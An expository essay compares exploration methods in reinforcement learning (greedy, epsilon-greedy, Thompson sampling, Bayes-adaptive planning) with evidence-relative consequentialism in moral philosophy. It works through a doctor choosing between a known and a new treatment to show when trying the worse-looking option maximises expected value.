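# Exploration and expected value: optimism, Bayes-adaptive agents and evidence-relative consequentialism

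## Expected value, evidence and exploration: the background

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, exploration means choosing an option at least partly to learn from the result. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. An agent needs to explore when it learns only about the options it takes. A doctor who always prescribes the drug with the best record never discovers whether a newer drug is better, but trying newer drugs will mean giving some patients a worse treatment than the existing one. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

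Optimistic methods handle the trade-off by choosing the option whose value is highest on the most favourable estimate the data still allow, often by adding a bonus to the estimated value of options the agent knows little about. Bayes-adaptive agents start from explicit probabilities about how the world works and plan for how those beliefs will change as they learn, so they value information to the extent that they expect it to improve later choices. Both approaches sometimes choose an option that looks worse than another on current estimates.

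Moral philosophers have independently developed the view that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences given the agent's evidence. Whether choosing the worse-looking option is wrong on this view depends on what "expected consequences" includes.

### The bandit problem

The simplest setting for studying exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces a row of machines, or arms, each of which pays a random amount whose average the gambler does not know. Playing an arm does not change how it pays out. In each of N rounds, the gambler picks one arm and sees only what that arm pays.

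The *reward* is the payout in a single round, and the *return* is the total reward over all N rounds, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N. When a problem has no fixed end, researchers usually keep the sum finite by discounting later rewards, multiplying the reward in round t by γ^(t−1) for some number γ between 0 and 1. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a machine that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 3.

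A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. One example is "Play each arm once, then always play the arm with the highest average so far." After its first few rounds, this policy is *greedy*, meaning that it chooses whatever is best on present estimates and ignores what the gambler could learn from a choice. A greedy policy can get stuck on the worse arm forever. Suppose there are two arms, and the better one pays nothing on its first play while the worse one pays 1. The better arm's average is now 0. The worse arm's average can fall but can never reach 0, because that arm has paid once, so the gambler never goes back to the better arm.

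Averages are not the only way to form estimates. A Bayesian gambler begins with a *prior*, a set of probabilities over how good each arm might be, and after seeing some data revises it by Bayes' rule into a *posterior*. Take an arm that either wins or loses, with an unknown success rate θ. A uniform prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 alike, so its mean is 0.5. After s wins and f losses the posterior density is proportional to θ^s(1−θ)^f, and its mean is

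(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

That mean is also the probability the gambler should assign to a win on the next play. After three wins and one loss, it is 4/6, or about 0.67, a little below the observed win rate of 0.75 because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.5.

*Regret* is the reward lost compared with always taking the option that is in fact best. If one arm wins 70% of the time and another 40%, each play of the worse arm adds 0.3 to expected regret, so twenty plays add 6. Regret is measured against the true success rates, which the gambler never sees. A gambler can therefore incur regret despite using the available information perfectly, or avoid it by staking everything on a hunch that happens to be right.

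A *Markov decision process* extends the bandit to problems where the agent's choices change its situation, as they do in most real problems. In a state s the agent takes an action a, collects a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. (A bandit is the special case with one state.) If the agent knows all these probabilities, it needs only the current state to choose its action, so textbooks often define a policy as a map from states to actions. An agent that is still learning needs its history as well, because the history is its data. Exploring is also harder than in a bandit, because finding out what lies in a distant state may take many moves that each look unrewarding, and the agent may be unable to get back from some of the places it tries.

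### Which consequences count

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, traditionally measures consequences by happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the classic utilitarians meant the consequences that actually follow. This leads to awkward verdicts. For example, if Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager who has asked for help, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident, Alice acted wrongly by this standard. Some utilitarians accept this but add that nobody should blame her.

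Others change the theory in one of several ways, which the encyclopedia distinguishes with a story about a family and some rotten meat. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot, though he would have noticed if he had been paying attention. His wife Carol sees that the meat is rotten and serves it anyway, hoping for the best. Their son Don, who knows too little about food to realise that rotten meat makes people ill, gives some to his little sister. In each case the meat makes the children ill.

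| What settles rightness | Alice (the bus) | Bob (missed the rot) | Carol (saw the rot) | Don (could not know) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consequences | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Objectively likely consequences | not wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Consequences the agent could reasonably foresee | not wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Consequences the agent did foresee | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |

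The standard that matters most for a learning agent is what it could reasonably foresee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* calls this Expectable Consequentialism: the right act is the one whose reasonably expectable consequences are best, and a 50% chance of a good result counts half as much as the certainty of it. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin so precisely that it always comes up heads, and someone presses the button without knowing whether it always yields heads or always tails. The objective chance of heads is 100%, but the *epistemic* probability, the confidence that this person's information supports, is 50%. Expectable Consequentialism uses the epistemic probability. Likewise, a slot machine's fixed but unknown success rate can differ from the rate the gambler has reason to expect.

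In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguishes three senses in which an act can be wrong. It is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it is wrong given how things really are, in the belief-relative sense if it is wrong given what the agent believes, and in the evidence-relative sense if it is wrong given what the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe. Alice's act is wrong only in the fact-relative sense. Bob's is wrong in the fact-relative and evidence-relative senses, but not in the belief-relative sense, since he thought the meat was fine. Philosophers also use "objective" and "subjective" here, but Parfit's labels are clearer because those two terms leave no clear place for what an agent could reasonably have foreseen.

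*Evidence-relative consequentialism*, then, is the view that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences given the evidence available to the agent. With e for the evidence, o for a possible outcome and V for its value, the right act a is the one that maximises

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a, e) · V(o), with the sum running over all outcomes.

P is the confidence that e supports, whether or not anyone has it. This is a claim about what makes acts right, which most consequentialists distinguish from claims about the method an agent should use to choose.

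Under Expectable Consequentialism, an act can be right even if the agent never estimated its consequences. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia, someone from a group named Tuberculosis Aid gives a householder a pamphlet that describes the group's evil plans on its second page. The householder, who does not care about tuberculosis, leaves the pamphlet unread and gives nothing. A minute's reading would have supported the same choice, so the act is right under Expectable Consequentialism. For those who find this too permissive, the encyclopedia offers Reasonable Consequentialism, which requires the agent to have actually reached a reasonable estimate beforehand, and Dual Consequentialism, on which "right" has one sense tied to the best consequences and another tied to the best reasonably expected ones. Similarly, if a program chooses the act that the evidence supports without ever calculating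 an expected value, the act is right under Expectable Consequentialism but not under Reasonable Consequentialism.

### Jackson's three drugs

The standard argument that what an agent ought to do depends on her evidence rather than on the facts uses a medical case. Donald Regan introduced the case's structure in 1980, and Frank Jackson recast it in 1991. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, sets out the version that Michael Zimmerman uses. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint, which will become permanently incurable if she doesn't treat it. Drug B will certainly cure him partially. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him. The cure is in fact A, but Jill cannot tell this from her evidence.

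If a complete cure has a value of 50, a partial cure 40, no treatment 0 and death −1000, then drug B has an expected value of 40. Drugs A and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −475. Zimmerman sets the value of death at −100, which gives A and C −25 each and doesn't change the ranking. With death at −1000, Jill would need to be about 99% sure that A was the cure for A to have a higher expected value than B.

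So on the evidence-relative view, Jill ought to give B, which is surely what a decent doctor would do. But she knows that one of the other two drugs would do more for her patient. If actual consequences determine what she ought to do, then she ought to give A, and she knows that giving B is wrong. Zimmerman thinks this refutes the actual-consequences view, because a conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong.

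The case is also a problem for one view that ties duty to the agent's beliefs. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, traces how W. D. Ross tied duty to the facts in 1930 but by 1939 tied it to the agent's own opinion of which act best suits the situation. On Ross's later view, B would not be Jill's duty, because she knows it isn't the best act. For this reason, Zimmerman (2006), in *Is Moral Obligation Objective or Subjective?*, distinguishes maximising expected value both from maximising actual value and from doing what one perceives to maximise actual value.

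An agent can also maximise expected value using whatever probabilities it happens to have. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, reads Jackson this way. On this reading, Jackson's position is belief-relative, because the probabilities are the agent's actual degrees of belief, not the ones the agent ought to have, although the ranking of outcomes is not up to the agent. The case of Bob and his hamburger tests this view against the evidence-relative view better than the drug case, where Jill's beliefs match her evidence and both views recommend B.

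If Smith is right, the case proves less than Zimmerman wants. Suppose Jill's philosophical evidence makes it 99.98% likely that obligation depends on the facts. Giving B is then almost certainly wrong, but she should plainly give it anyway. If a conscientious doctor may run that high a risk of doing wrong, Smith sees no good reason to forbid her from doing what she outright believes is wrong.

Smith's other objection uses Zimmerman's argument against his own view. Harry, also a physician, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe one of two treatments. Any of the three might end well, but the patient might lose the use of a foot if he does nothing, and the use of a hand if he treats her. Harry cannot estimate the probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. A careful doctor would still do nothing. The reasoning Zimmerman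 used to reject actual value as the measure of obligation therefore rules out expected value too.

A review of Zimmerman's later work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he has since changed his view. He now takes the relevant probabilities to be the agent's justified degrees of belief, which leave out evidence that the agent has but has not yet used. Harry has not worked out the probabilities, so they do not affect what he ought to do. The reviewer finds it odd that, on this view, a doctor who thinks harder about the evidence she already has changes her obligation rather than discovering what it was all along.

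Smith's objections seem sound, but they apply only to the claim that there is one true sense of "ought" and that the drug case reveals it. Smith does not deny that Jill ought, in some sense, to give drug B. That weaker claim is enough to make evidence-relative consequentialism a serious standard for judging choices under uncertainty, and the comparison with learning algorithms requires nothing stronger.

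### The reinforcement learner as a utilitarian

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learner reasons as a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by its own contribution to the good and counts only pleasure and pain. Roff breaks reinforcement learning into a policy, a reward signal that marks what is immediately good, and a value function that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. For the utilitarian, pleasure and pain serve as the reward signal, and estimates of future happiness guide the choice of act. Both the learner and the utilitarian treat the good as fixed from outside and try to get as much of it as possible over the long run. Roff adds that the learner resembles a utilitarian who judges acts by their expected rather than actual consequences, since it always acts on estimates and corrects them as results come in.

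Calling a reinforcement learner "utilitarian" is a slight overstatement. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness, while the learner's reward is whatever its designers chose, which might be points in a video game. But the comparison is fair when the reward is something like the number of patients who recover.

The comparison also leaves out the important question of how much of today's reward a learner should give up for better estimates tomorrow. A utilitarian with estimates does resemble a learner with estimates, but the learner must act in order to learn, and its choices determine which estimates it will have later. At one point Roff offers a greedy algorithm as an example of a direct maximising procedure. In a one-off choice like Jill's, the greedy option is also the one with the highest expected value. In a bandit problem this is far from obvious, as the gambler who never goes back to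 the better arm suggests.

### Two treatments

In a simple example, a doctor has two treatments for the same illness. The known treatment succeeds with probability 0.6, an estimate based on so many cases that further ones will not change it. The new treatment has an unknown success rate, over which the doctor has a uniform prior with mean 0.5. The doctor's evidence also supports this prior, so the belief-relative and evidence-relative standards agree. N patients arrive one after another, and the doctor sees the result of each treatment before treating the next patient. The return is the total number of patients cured, with no discounting. This is a two-armed bandit in which one arm's success rate is known.

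The known treatment gives the next patient a 0.6 chance of a cure, and the new one gives a 0.5 chance. A greedy doctor, who considers only that patient, therefore chooses the known treatment. She learns nothing from the result, so she faces the same comparison with every later patient and never tries the new treatment, even if it would cure 95% of patients.

Yet on the doctor's prior there is a 40% chance that the new treatment is better. One success with it would raise its estimated rate to 2/3, above the known treatment's 0.6, and one failure would lower it to 1/3. Unlike Jill, who had a single patient and no later choice that her prescription could inform, this doctor has N patients and can use whatever she learns from the next one on all the rest. Does a rule that gives the next patient the new treatment depart from expected value?

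## The view that exploring departs from expected value

By the usual definitions in reinforcement learning, a doctor who gives the next patient the new treatment departs from expected value. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, the standard introduction to the field, an agent exploits when it takes a greedy option, meaning one with the highest estimated value, and explores when it takes any other. So an agent explores only when it takes an option that it estimates to be worse than another.

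Other authors describe exploration the same way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls it "taking actions that don't seem ideal given current information". *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) uses "exploration" and "the selection of sub-optimal actions" as synonyms in describing early work on mazes that change over time.

The doctor's case shows that this view makes a substantive claim. Her estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 already reflect everything she knows about the two treatments, including how little she knows about the new one. If she prescribes the new one, she lowers this patient's chance of a cure by ten percentage points, and whatever she learns will help other people. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, raise the practical objection that exploration can be wasteful and risky for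 the current user, and arguably unfair, since most of the benefit goes to future users. If there were no later patients, prescribing the new treatment would be wrong on the evidence-relative view because the evidence favours the other treatment, just as Jill's giving drug A is wrong on that view because the evidence favours another option.

### Three meanings of "best in expectation"

How far this argument reaches depends on what the doctor is supposed to be maximising. There are three candidates.

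The narrowest is *immediate reward*. The agent picks the option a with the highest expected reward in the current round, E[Rₜ | a, h], where h is the history so far, and ignores every later round.

An agent can instead care about the whole return but treat its present estimates as settled facts. This is *certainty equivalence*. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, defines it as using a point estimate for an unknown parameter θ as if it were the true value. If θ̂ is the estimate, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

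E[Rₜ + … + R_N | π, θ = θ̂].

The textbook uses this as its core baseline for reinforcement learning problems and finds it surprisingly competitive.

The widest candidate is *expected return with later learning counted*. Here the agent maximises

E[Rₜ + … + R_N | π, h],

averaging over every value of θ that its evidence leaves open, and π may respond to results that the agent has not yet seen.

Immediate reward and certainty equivalence can favor different actions when an action changes the agent's situation. Suppose a robot can pick up 1 point where it stands or walk through two empty rooms to a place where it expects 10. It takes the 1 point if it maximizes immediate reward, but walks if it follows certainty equivalence. In a bandit, the agent's choice doesn't affect its later options, so under either standard it picks the arm with the highest estimate.

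If the doctor takes the cure rates of 0.6 and 0.5 as settled, the known treatment always has the higher expected value. Giving it to all N patients should cure 0.6N of them, against 0.5N with the new one, so the ranking is the same for any number of patients.

Once later learning counts, the number of patients matters. Take 100 patients and a crude plan: give the first one the new treatment, use it for everyone else if it works, and otherwise go back to the known one. The expected number of cures is

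0.5 + 99 × (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 63.2,

against 60 for the known treatment throughout. (A Bayes-adaptive agent would find a better plan than this one.) With a single patient there is nobody left to benefit, and the known treatment wins.

Control engineers met the same problem in the 1960s, when Alexander Feldbaum gave the name *dual control* to steering a system while also learning how it responds. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a controller that tries to hold a quantity x at zero. The controller applies a push u, and the next value is ax + bu plus noise. It does not know b, the strength of its own push, for which it has a mean estimate μ with variance σ². The cost is the square of the next value plus Uu², where U is the price of pushing. The certainty-equivalent push is

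u = −aμx / (U + μ²),

and the push that minimises the expected cost of the next step alone is

u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²).

Engineers call this second rule "cautious" control. It takes full account of what the controller doesn't know, but it can prevent the controller from ever finding out. If a, x, μ, U and the noise variance are all 1 and σ² is 98, the certainty-equivalent push is −0.5, and seeing its effect cuts the variance from 98 to about 4. The cautious push is −0.01, which is too small to reveal much, so the variance stays at about 97 and the next push will be small too. Klenske and Hennig report that engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. They find that when the controller plans for two steps, the first push with the lowest expected total cost is no longer zero, because a larger push gives the controller more information for choosing the second.

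In some problems, an agent loses nothing by ignoring what it will learn later. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a theorem of Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse that, in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the controller's actions cannot change how uncertain it will be later. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a counterexample to the "only if" part, showing that certainty equivalence can be optimal even when actions do affect the uncertainty. The "if" part still stands, so an agent that will learn the same amount whatever it does has no reason to give up reward for information. This doesn't apply to the doctor, who learns about the new treatment only by using it.

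### Departing by chance

Some popular methods depart from the greedy choice at random. In the simplest, *epsilon-greedy*, the agent takes the greedy option with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the options, including the greedy one. If the doctor sets ε at 0.1, she gives about 5% of her patients the treatment that looks worse. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the deep Q-network, a program that learned arcade games from screen images, chose its joystick moves this way.

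Epsilon-greedy maximises estimated immediate reward among rules that give each of K options a probability of at least ε/K. But the doctor has no reason to care about maximising reward under that constraint, because the minimum probability is arbitrary. It stays the same however many patients are left, so she would experiment on her last patient as readily as on her first.

Epsilon-greedy exploration also ignores which options are worth testing. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with three actions. The agent has tried two of them a thousand times each and puts their success rates very close to 0.6 and 0.4. It has tried the third only a few times and estimates its success rate at about 0.4 too. The third might well be the best and the second almost certainly isn't, yet epsilon-greedy gives them equal numbers of trials. Random choice can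 also do damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that an epsilon-greedy agent doesn't try to avoid actions that could destroy it or trap it permanently.

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating patients in medical trials, directs the randomness better. In each round the agent

1. draws one hypothesis about the success rates from its posterior,
2. takes the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and
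3. observes the result and updates the posterior.

The doctor would draw a success rate for the new treatment uniformly between 0 and 1 and prescribe the treatment if the draw came out above 0.6, which happens 40% of the time. That chance rises to 64% after one success and falls to 16% after one failure. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains that researchers also call the method probability matching because the agent chooses each action with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one. For the three actions in the tutorial's example, Russo and colleagues put those probabilities at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the agent almost never tries the second action. Lu and colleagues describe a version for deep networks that trains several networks on slightly perturbed data, picks one at random and follows it for several steps.

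However, Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is best, rather than always choosing the option with the highest expected value. If the doctor has only one patient left, it still prescribes the new treatment 40% of the time, which lowers the expected number of cures by 0.04 and benefits no one. The new treatment is then the wrong choice by all three standards, including the one that counts later learning. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) acknowledges that the method could be called suboptimal, since an exact solution exists for bandits with a known prior and discounted rewards.

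What, then, does Thompson sampling maximise? Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, call it a heuristic that came without an explicit objective, and they work one out after the fact. With two options, let x be the expected reward of the next round and M the expected success rate of whichever option is really better. Thompson sampling then chooses its probabilities so as to minimise

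(M − x)² + νx.

The first term pulls the agent towards the best achievable reward. The second penalises immediate reward, and its weight ν measures how uncertain the agent still is about which option is better. Formally, ν is the covariance between the difference in the two success rates and the sign of that difference. For the doctor, M is 0.68 and ν is 0.24, so the minimum is at x = 0.56. This matches the direct calculation, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6, and is below the 0.6 a greedy doctor would get.

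So Thompson sampling has a coherent objective at each step, but that objective contains a penalty on immediate reward and no term for the number of rounds left. Qu and colleagues also derive a rival policy by planning ahead over the agent's future beliefs to minimize the running total of squared expected regret. In their simulations, it had substantially less ordinary regret than Thompson sampling. The case for Thompson sampling rests on its speed, its strong record in practice and its long-run guarantees, none of which makes each of its choices the best one in expectation.

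### What pure greed costs

If exploring means choosing what looks worse, an agent that never explores should do well. Sutton and Barto test this on 2,000 randomly generated bandit problems with ten options each. They draw each option's true value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward from a normal distribution with that value as its mean and the same variance. They run every method on each problem for 1,000 steps, estimating an option's value as the average of the rewards received from it.

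The greedy method improved slightly faster than the others at the start, then levelled off at an average reward of about 1 per step, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. It found the best option in only about a third of the problems. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 usually found the best option sooner than with ε = 0.01, but it could never choose it more than 91% of the time, because it kept picking at random even after it had nothing left to learn. Even with perfect knowledge, these random picks would limit its average to about 1.4. With ε = 0.01 the method learned more slowly, but its average can reach about 1.53, and Sutton and Barto expect it to overtake ε = 0.1 eventually.

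They attribute the greedy method's failures to disappointing first samples of the best option. This is probably only part of the explanation. All the estimates start at zero, so once the greedy method finds an option whose average stays above zero, it never tries the options it hasn't yet sampled. In many runs it may never have sampled the best option.

An agent that starts with a Bayesian prior and always chooses the option with the highest estimated success rate can still settle on the worst one. Russo and colleagues simulate three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and give the agent uniform priors. If the agent tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises to 0.75, while its estimates for the other two remain at 0.5. Further trials bring the 0.75 down towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing the worst option.

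*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that no fixed trial period at the beginning is long enough for a greedy agent in every ordinary bandit. However long the trial lasts, the better option may fail every time while a worse one succeeds at least once. The agent is then stuck with a worse option, as the gambler was after one unlucky play. A longer trial makes this less likely, but when it happens the loss grows with every further round. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports proofs that such failures can have a substantial probability even when the agent starts with many samples of each option, and that Bayesian agents can fail this way too.

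### When greedy choice is enough

Greedy choice sometimes succeeds, and Slivkins and colleagues identify when. Suppose the known treatment cures 60% of patients and the new one cures 80%. A rival hypothesis agrees about the known treatment but says the new one cures only 40%. If the rival hypothesis were true, the known treatment would be the right choice, and treating more patients with it would provide no evidence against that hypothesis. Slivkins and colleagues call a hypothesis like this a *decoy*. For problems with finitely many hypotheses, they prove that greedy choice succeeds whatever data the agent starts with if and only if there is no decoy. Success here means that average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If there is a decoy, a greedy agent that starts with a single sample of each option has some chance, possibly very small, of forever choosing the option that would be best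 if the decoy were true.

The doctor would face no decoy if she knew that the two cure rates added up to 1.4. She would learn from using the known treatment that its rate was 0.6, and could then infer that the other's was 0.8. Most bandit problems don't allow this kind of inference, and in several standard families greedy choice fails on almost every instance. Slivkins and colleagues also show that where greedy choice succeeds, almost any sensible algorithm does too, so being greedy contributes little to the success.

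Greedy choice does better when patients differ. If one treatment looks best for the young and another for the old, the doctor collects data on both without ever prescribing what looks worse. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy choice succeeds if the patients are varied enough and rewards depend linearly on their characteristics. Greedy choice can also do well when there are many options and little time. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that it beat a standard optimistic method under those conditions, but that the optimistic method did better over a long horizon.

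The most favourable recent result comes from Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*. Their agent always takes the option with the highest score

(S + α) / (N + β),

where S counts the option's successes, N its trials, and α and β are constants that stand for imaginary successes and trials. They split regret into two parts. One is the cost of trying inferior options before abandoning them, and the other is the cost of settling on a worse option for good. Larger constants raise the first cost and cut the second exponentially. In a long series of simulations over fixed horizons, well-chosen constants matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods.

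The result is useful, but the rule is only loosely "greedy". The analysis requires α/β to be at least as high as the best option's true success rate, so an option with little data gets an inflated score. With α = 4 and β = 5, a treatment that has failed in its only patient scores 0.67, while the doctor's posterior mean for it would be 0.33. If she followed the score, she would keep prescribing it over the known treatment, and by her own estimates she would be exploring.

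*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) is a similar case. It studies agents that are penalized for moving away from a fixed reference policy that already chooses partly at random. When the penalty is strong, the agent stays random enough to learn what it needs without an exploration bonus. As the penalty weakens, the agent becomes less random and a bonus becomes worthwhile.

### Where the definition stops

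Sutton and Barto write that exploiting is right for maximising expected reward on a single step, but that exploring may produce more reward in the long run, depending on the estimates, the uncertainties and the number of steps left. Their ranking of options by estimated value leaves out what the agent would learn from each choice, so the plan with the highest expected return can begin with an option that ranks second. Amin and colleagues have a separate category, deliberate exploration, for agents that try to balance exploring and exploiting optimally.

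Exploring therefore departs from expected value if expected value means immediate reward, and it does so in any bandit if expected value means certainty equivalence. A doctor who chooses her last patient's treatment at random also departs from expected value, whichever standard one uses. But the same does not follow for a doctor with 100 patients, who expects 63.2 cures if she starts with the new treatment and 60 if she never tries it.

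## The view that exploring is expected-value choice: Bayes-adaptive agents

The doctor who expects 63.2 cures from 100 patients lets a single trial of the new treatment decide which treatment she uses from then on. If she instead gives the new treatment to the first ten patients and then continues with whichever treatment has the higher estimate, she expects about 65.3 cures. No plan can average more than 68, which is what she would expect if she knew from the start which treatment was better. A Bayes-adaptive agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value by treating its own beliefs as part of its situation.

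Such an agent explores in order to maximise expected value. It tries the new treatment exactly when the best plan that begins that way has a higher expected return than any other. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* that Bayesian agents face no exploration dilemma at all. They blame the dilemma on methods that define the best behaviour in terms of the true environment, which the agent cannot see. A Bayes-adaptive agent's best behaviour depends only on its prior and what it has observed, so the agent can always work it out with enough computing power.

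That seems right, although the doctor's first patient still gets the treatment that is less likely to work. The doctor no longer needs a separate rule to decide when this is worth it, because the gain and the loss are both measured in expected cures.

### Planning over beliefs

The standard model is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) credit it to Michael Duff's 2002 work. Fellows and colleagues also cite J. J. Martin, who wrote in 1967 about solving such problems by planning.

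A learning agent needs its history as well as its current state, so the model expands the state to a pair (s, b), where s is the physical situation and b is the agent's belief about how the world works.

The Chain problem is a common test for these methods. The agent moves along a row of five positions. One action moves it a step to the right with probability 0.8 and back to the start with probability 0.2, and the other reverses these probabilities. Going back to the start gives a reward of 2, while at the far end the agent can collect a reward of 10 several times before it slips back. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not the probabilities.

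The agent's belief can then be a table of counts. Suppose that for the first action at the starting position, the table records 3 steps to the right and 1 return to the start, including some imaginary cases that represent the prior. The agent's *predictive* probability of a step to the right is then 3/4. If it takes the action and moves right, the counts become 4 and 1, and if it returns to the start, they become 3 and 2. Bayes' rule determines the new belief in either case, so the agent is uncertain only about which result it will see.

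This turns learning into planning. The agent doesn't know the true chance of slipping back, but its prior settles how likely it should think each result is and what it should believe afterwards. The pair (s, b) therefore changes with known probabilities, just as the state does in an ordinary Markov decision process, and the same equation applies. That equation is Richard Bellman's:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ · Σ P(s′, r | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ].

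V(s, b) is the highest expected return available from situation s with belief b. R(s, b, a) is the expected immediate reward, averaged over everything the belief leaves open. The sum runs over every next situation s′ and reward r, each weighted by its predictive probability, and b′ is the posterior after seeing them. In a problem with a last round, the agent can solve the equation by *backward induction*. It works out the best action for every possible belief in the last round, uses those values for the round before, and continues back to the present. (The number of pairs usually grows exponentially with how far ahead it plans.)

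### The doctor's problem, solved

The doctor's physical situation never changes, so only her belief matters, and two numbers describe it: i cures and j failures with the new treatment so far. Her estimate for that treatment is m = (i + 1) / (i + j + 2). With n patients left and no discounting, Bellman's equation becomes

Vₙ(i, j) = max { 0.6 + Vₙ₋₁(i, j),  m · [1 + Vₙ₋₁(i+1, j)] + (1 − m) · Vₙ₋₁(i, j+1) }.

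The first option is the known treatment, which leaves the belief alone. The second is the new one.

Start with three patients and work backwards. For the last patient, the doctor simply takes the higher estimate. Now suppose that two patients remain and the new treatment has cured the only patient who received it, so its estimate is 2/3. Using it again gives

2/3 × (1 + 3/4) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367,

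which beats the 1.267 she expects if she goes back to the known treatment for the next patient. If the new treatment failed instead, its estimate is 1/3, and the known treatment for both remaining patients is best, with 1.2 expected cures. So trying the new treatment on the first of three patients gives

0.5 × (1 + 1.367) + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783.

Using the known treatment throughout gives 1.8. With three patients the doctor should not experiment.

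With four patients, she should start with the new treatment. The table shows the tree of possibilities she can reach if she does and chooses well afterwards. The last two columns give the expected number of cures among the remaining patients for each choice of next treatment, assuming she makes the best choices after that.

| Results with the new treatment | Chance of getting here | Patients left | New treatment next | Known treatment next |
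|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 4 | 2.433 | 2.400 |
| cured | 1/2 | 3 | 2.067 | 1.967 |
| not cured | 1/2 | 3 | 1.533 | 1.800 |
| cured, cured | 1/3 | 2 | 1.500 | 1.350 |
| cured, not cured | 1/6 | 2 | 1.100 | 1.200 |
| cured, cured, cured | 1/4 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| cured, cured, not cured | 1/12 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The top row is calculated from the two rows below it: 0.5 × (1 + 2.067) + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.433. The treatment with the lower estimated success rate now has the higher expected value, by a thirtieth of a cure.

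That small margin comes from the doctor's ability to return to the known treatment even after the new one cures the first patient. If the first result decided the treatment for the other three patients, she would expect exactly 2.4 cures, the same as if she had never tried the new treatment. But there is a one in six chance that the new treatment cures the first patient and fails the second. She then uses the known treatment for the last two, which gives 0.2 more expected cures than continuing with the new one. This raises the overall expectation by a sixth of 0.2, or about 0.033.

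Under this plan, the doctor also drops the new treatment for good if it fails with the first patient, even though there is still a 16% chance that it is the better one.

Thompson sampling gives about 2.33 expected cures from four patients, fewer than either plan here, including the one in which the doctor never experiments. It does worse because it sometimes tests too late to use the result and sometimes keeps testing after failures.

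### Where the value of information sits

In Bellman's equation, information raises the value of an action only through b′, the belief the agent will hold when it next chooses. The equation has no bonus for uncertainty and no term that measures information.

We can measure the value of the information by comparing the doctor with one who makes the same first choice but plans as if she would never revise her estimates. Wei (2024) uses a similar comparison to define the value of information in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. Engineers call planning without later revisions *open-loop*. An open-loop doctor who gives the first of four patients the new treatment expects 0.5 cures from that patient and 3 × 0.6 from the others, or 2.3 in total. A doctor who does revise her estimates expects 2.433, so the information is worth 0.133 cures. For the new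 treatment to be the better first choice, this value has to exceed 0.1, the expected loss on the first patient.

| Patients | Expected loss on the first patient | Value of information | Net gain from trying the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.083 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.133 | +0.033 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.187 | +0.087 |

The loss stays the same, but the value of the information grows with the number of people who can benefit from it. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling lack this dependence on the horizon.

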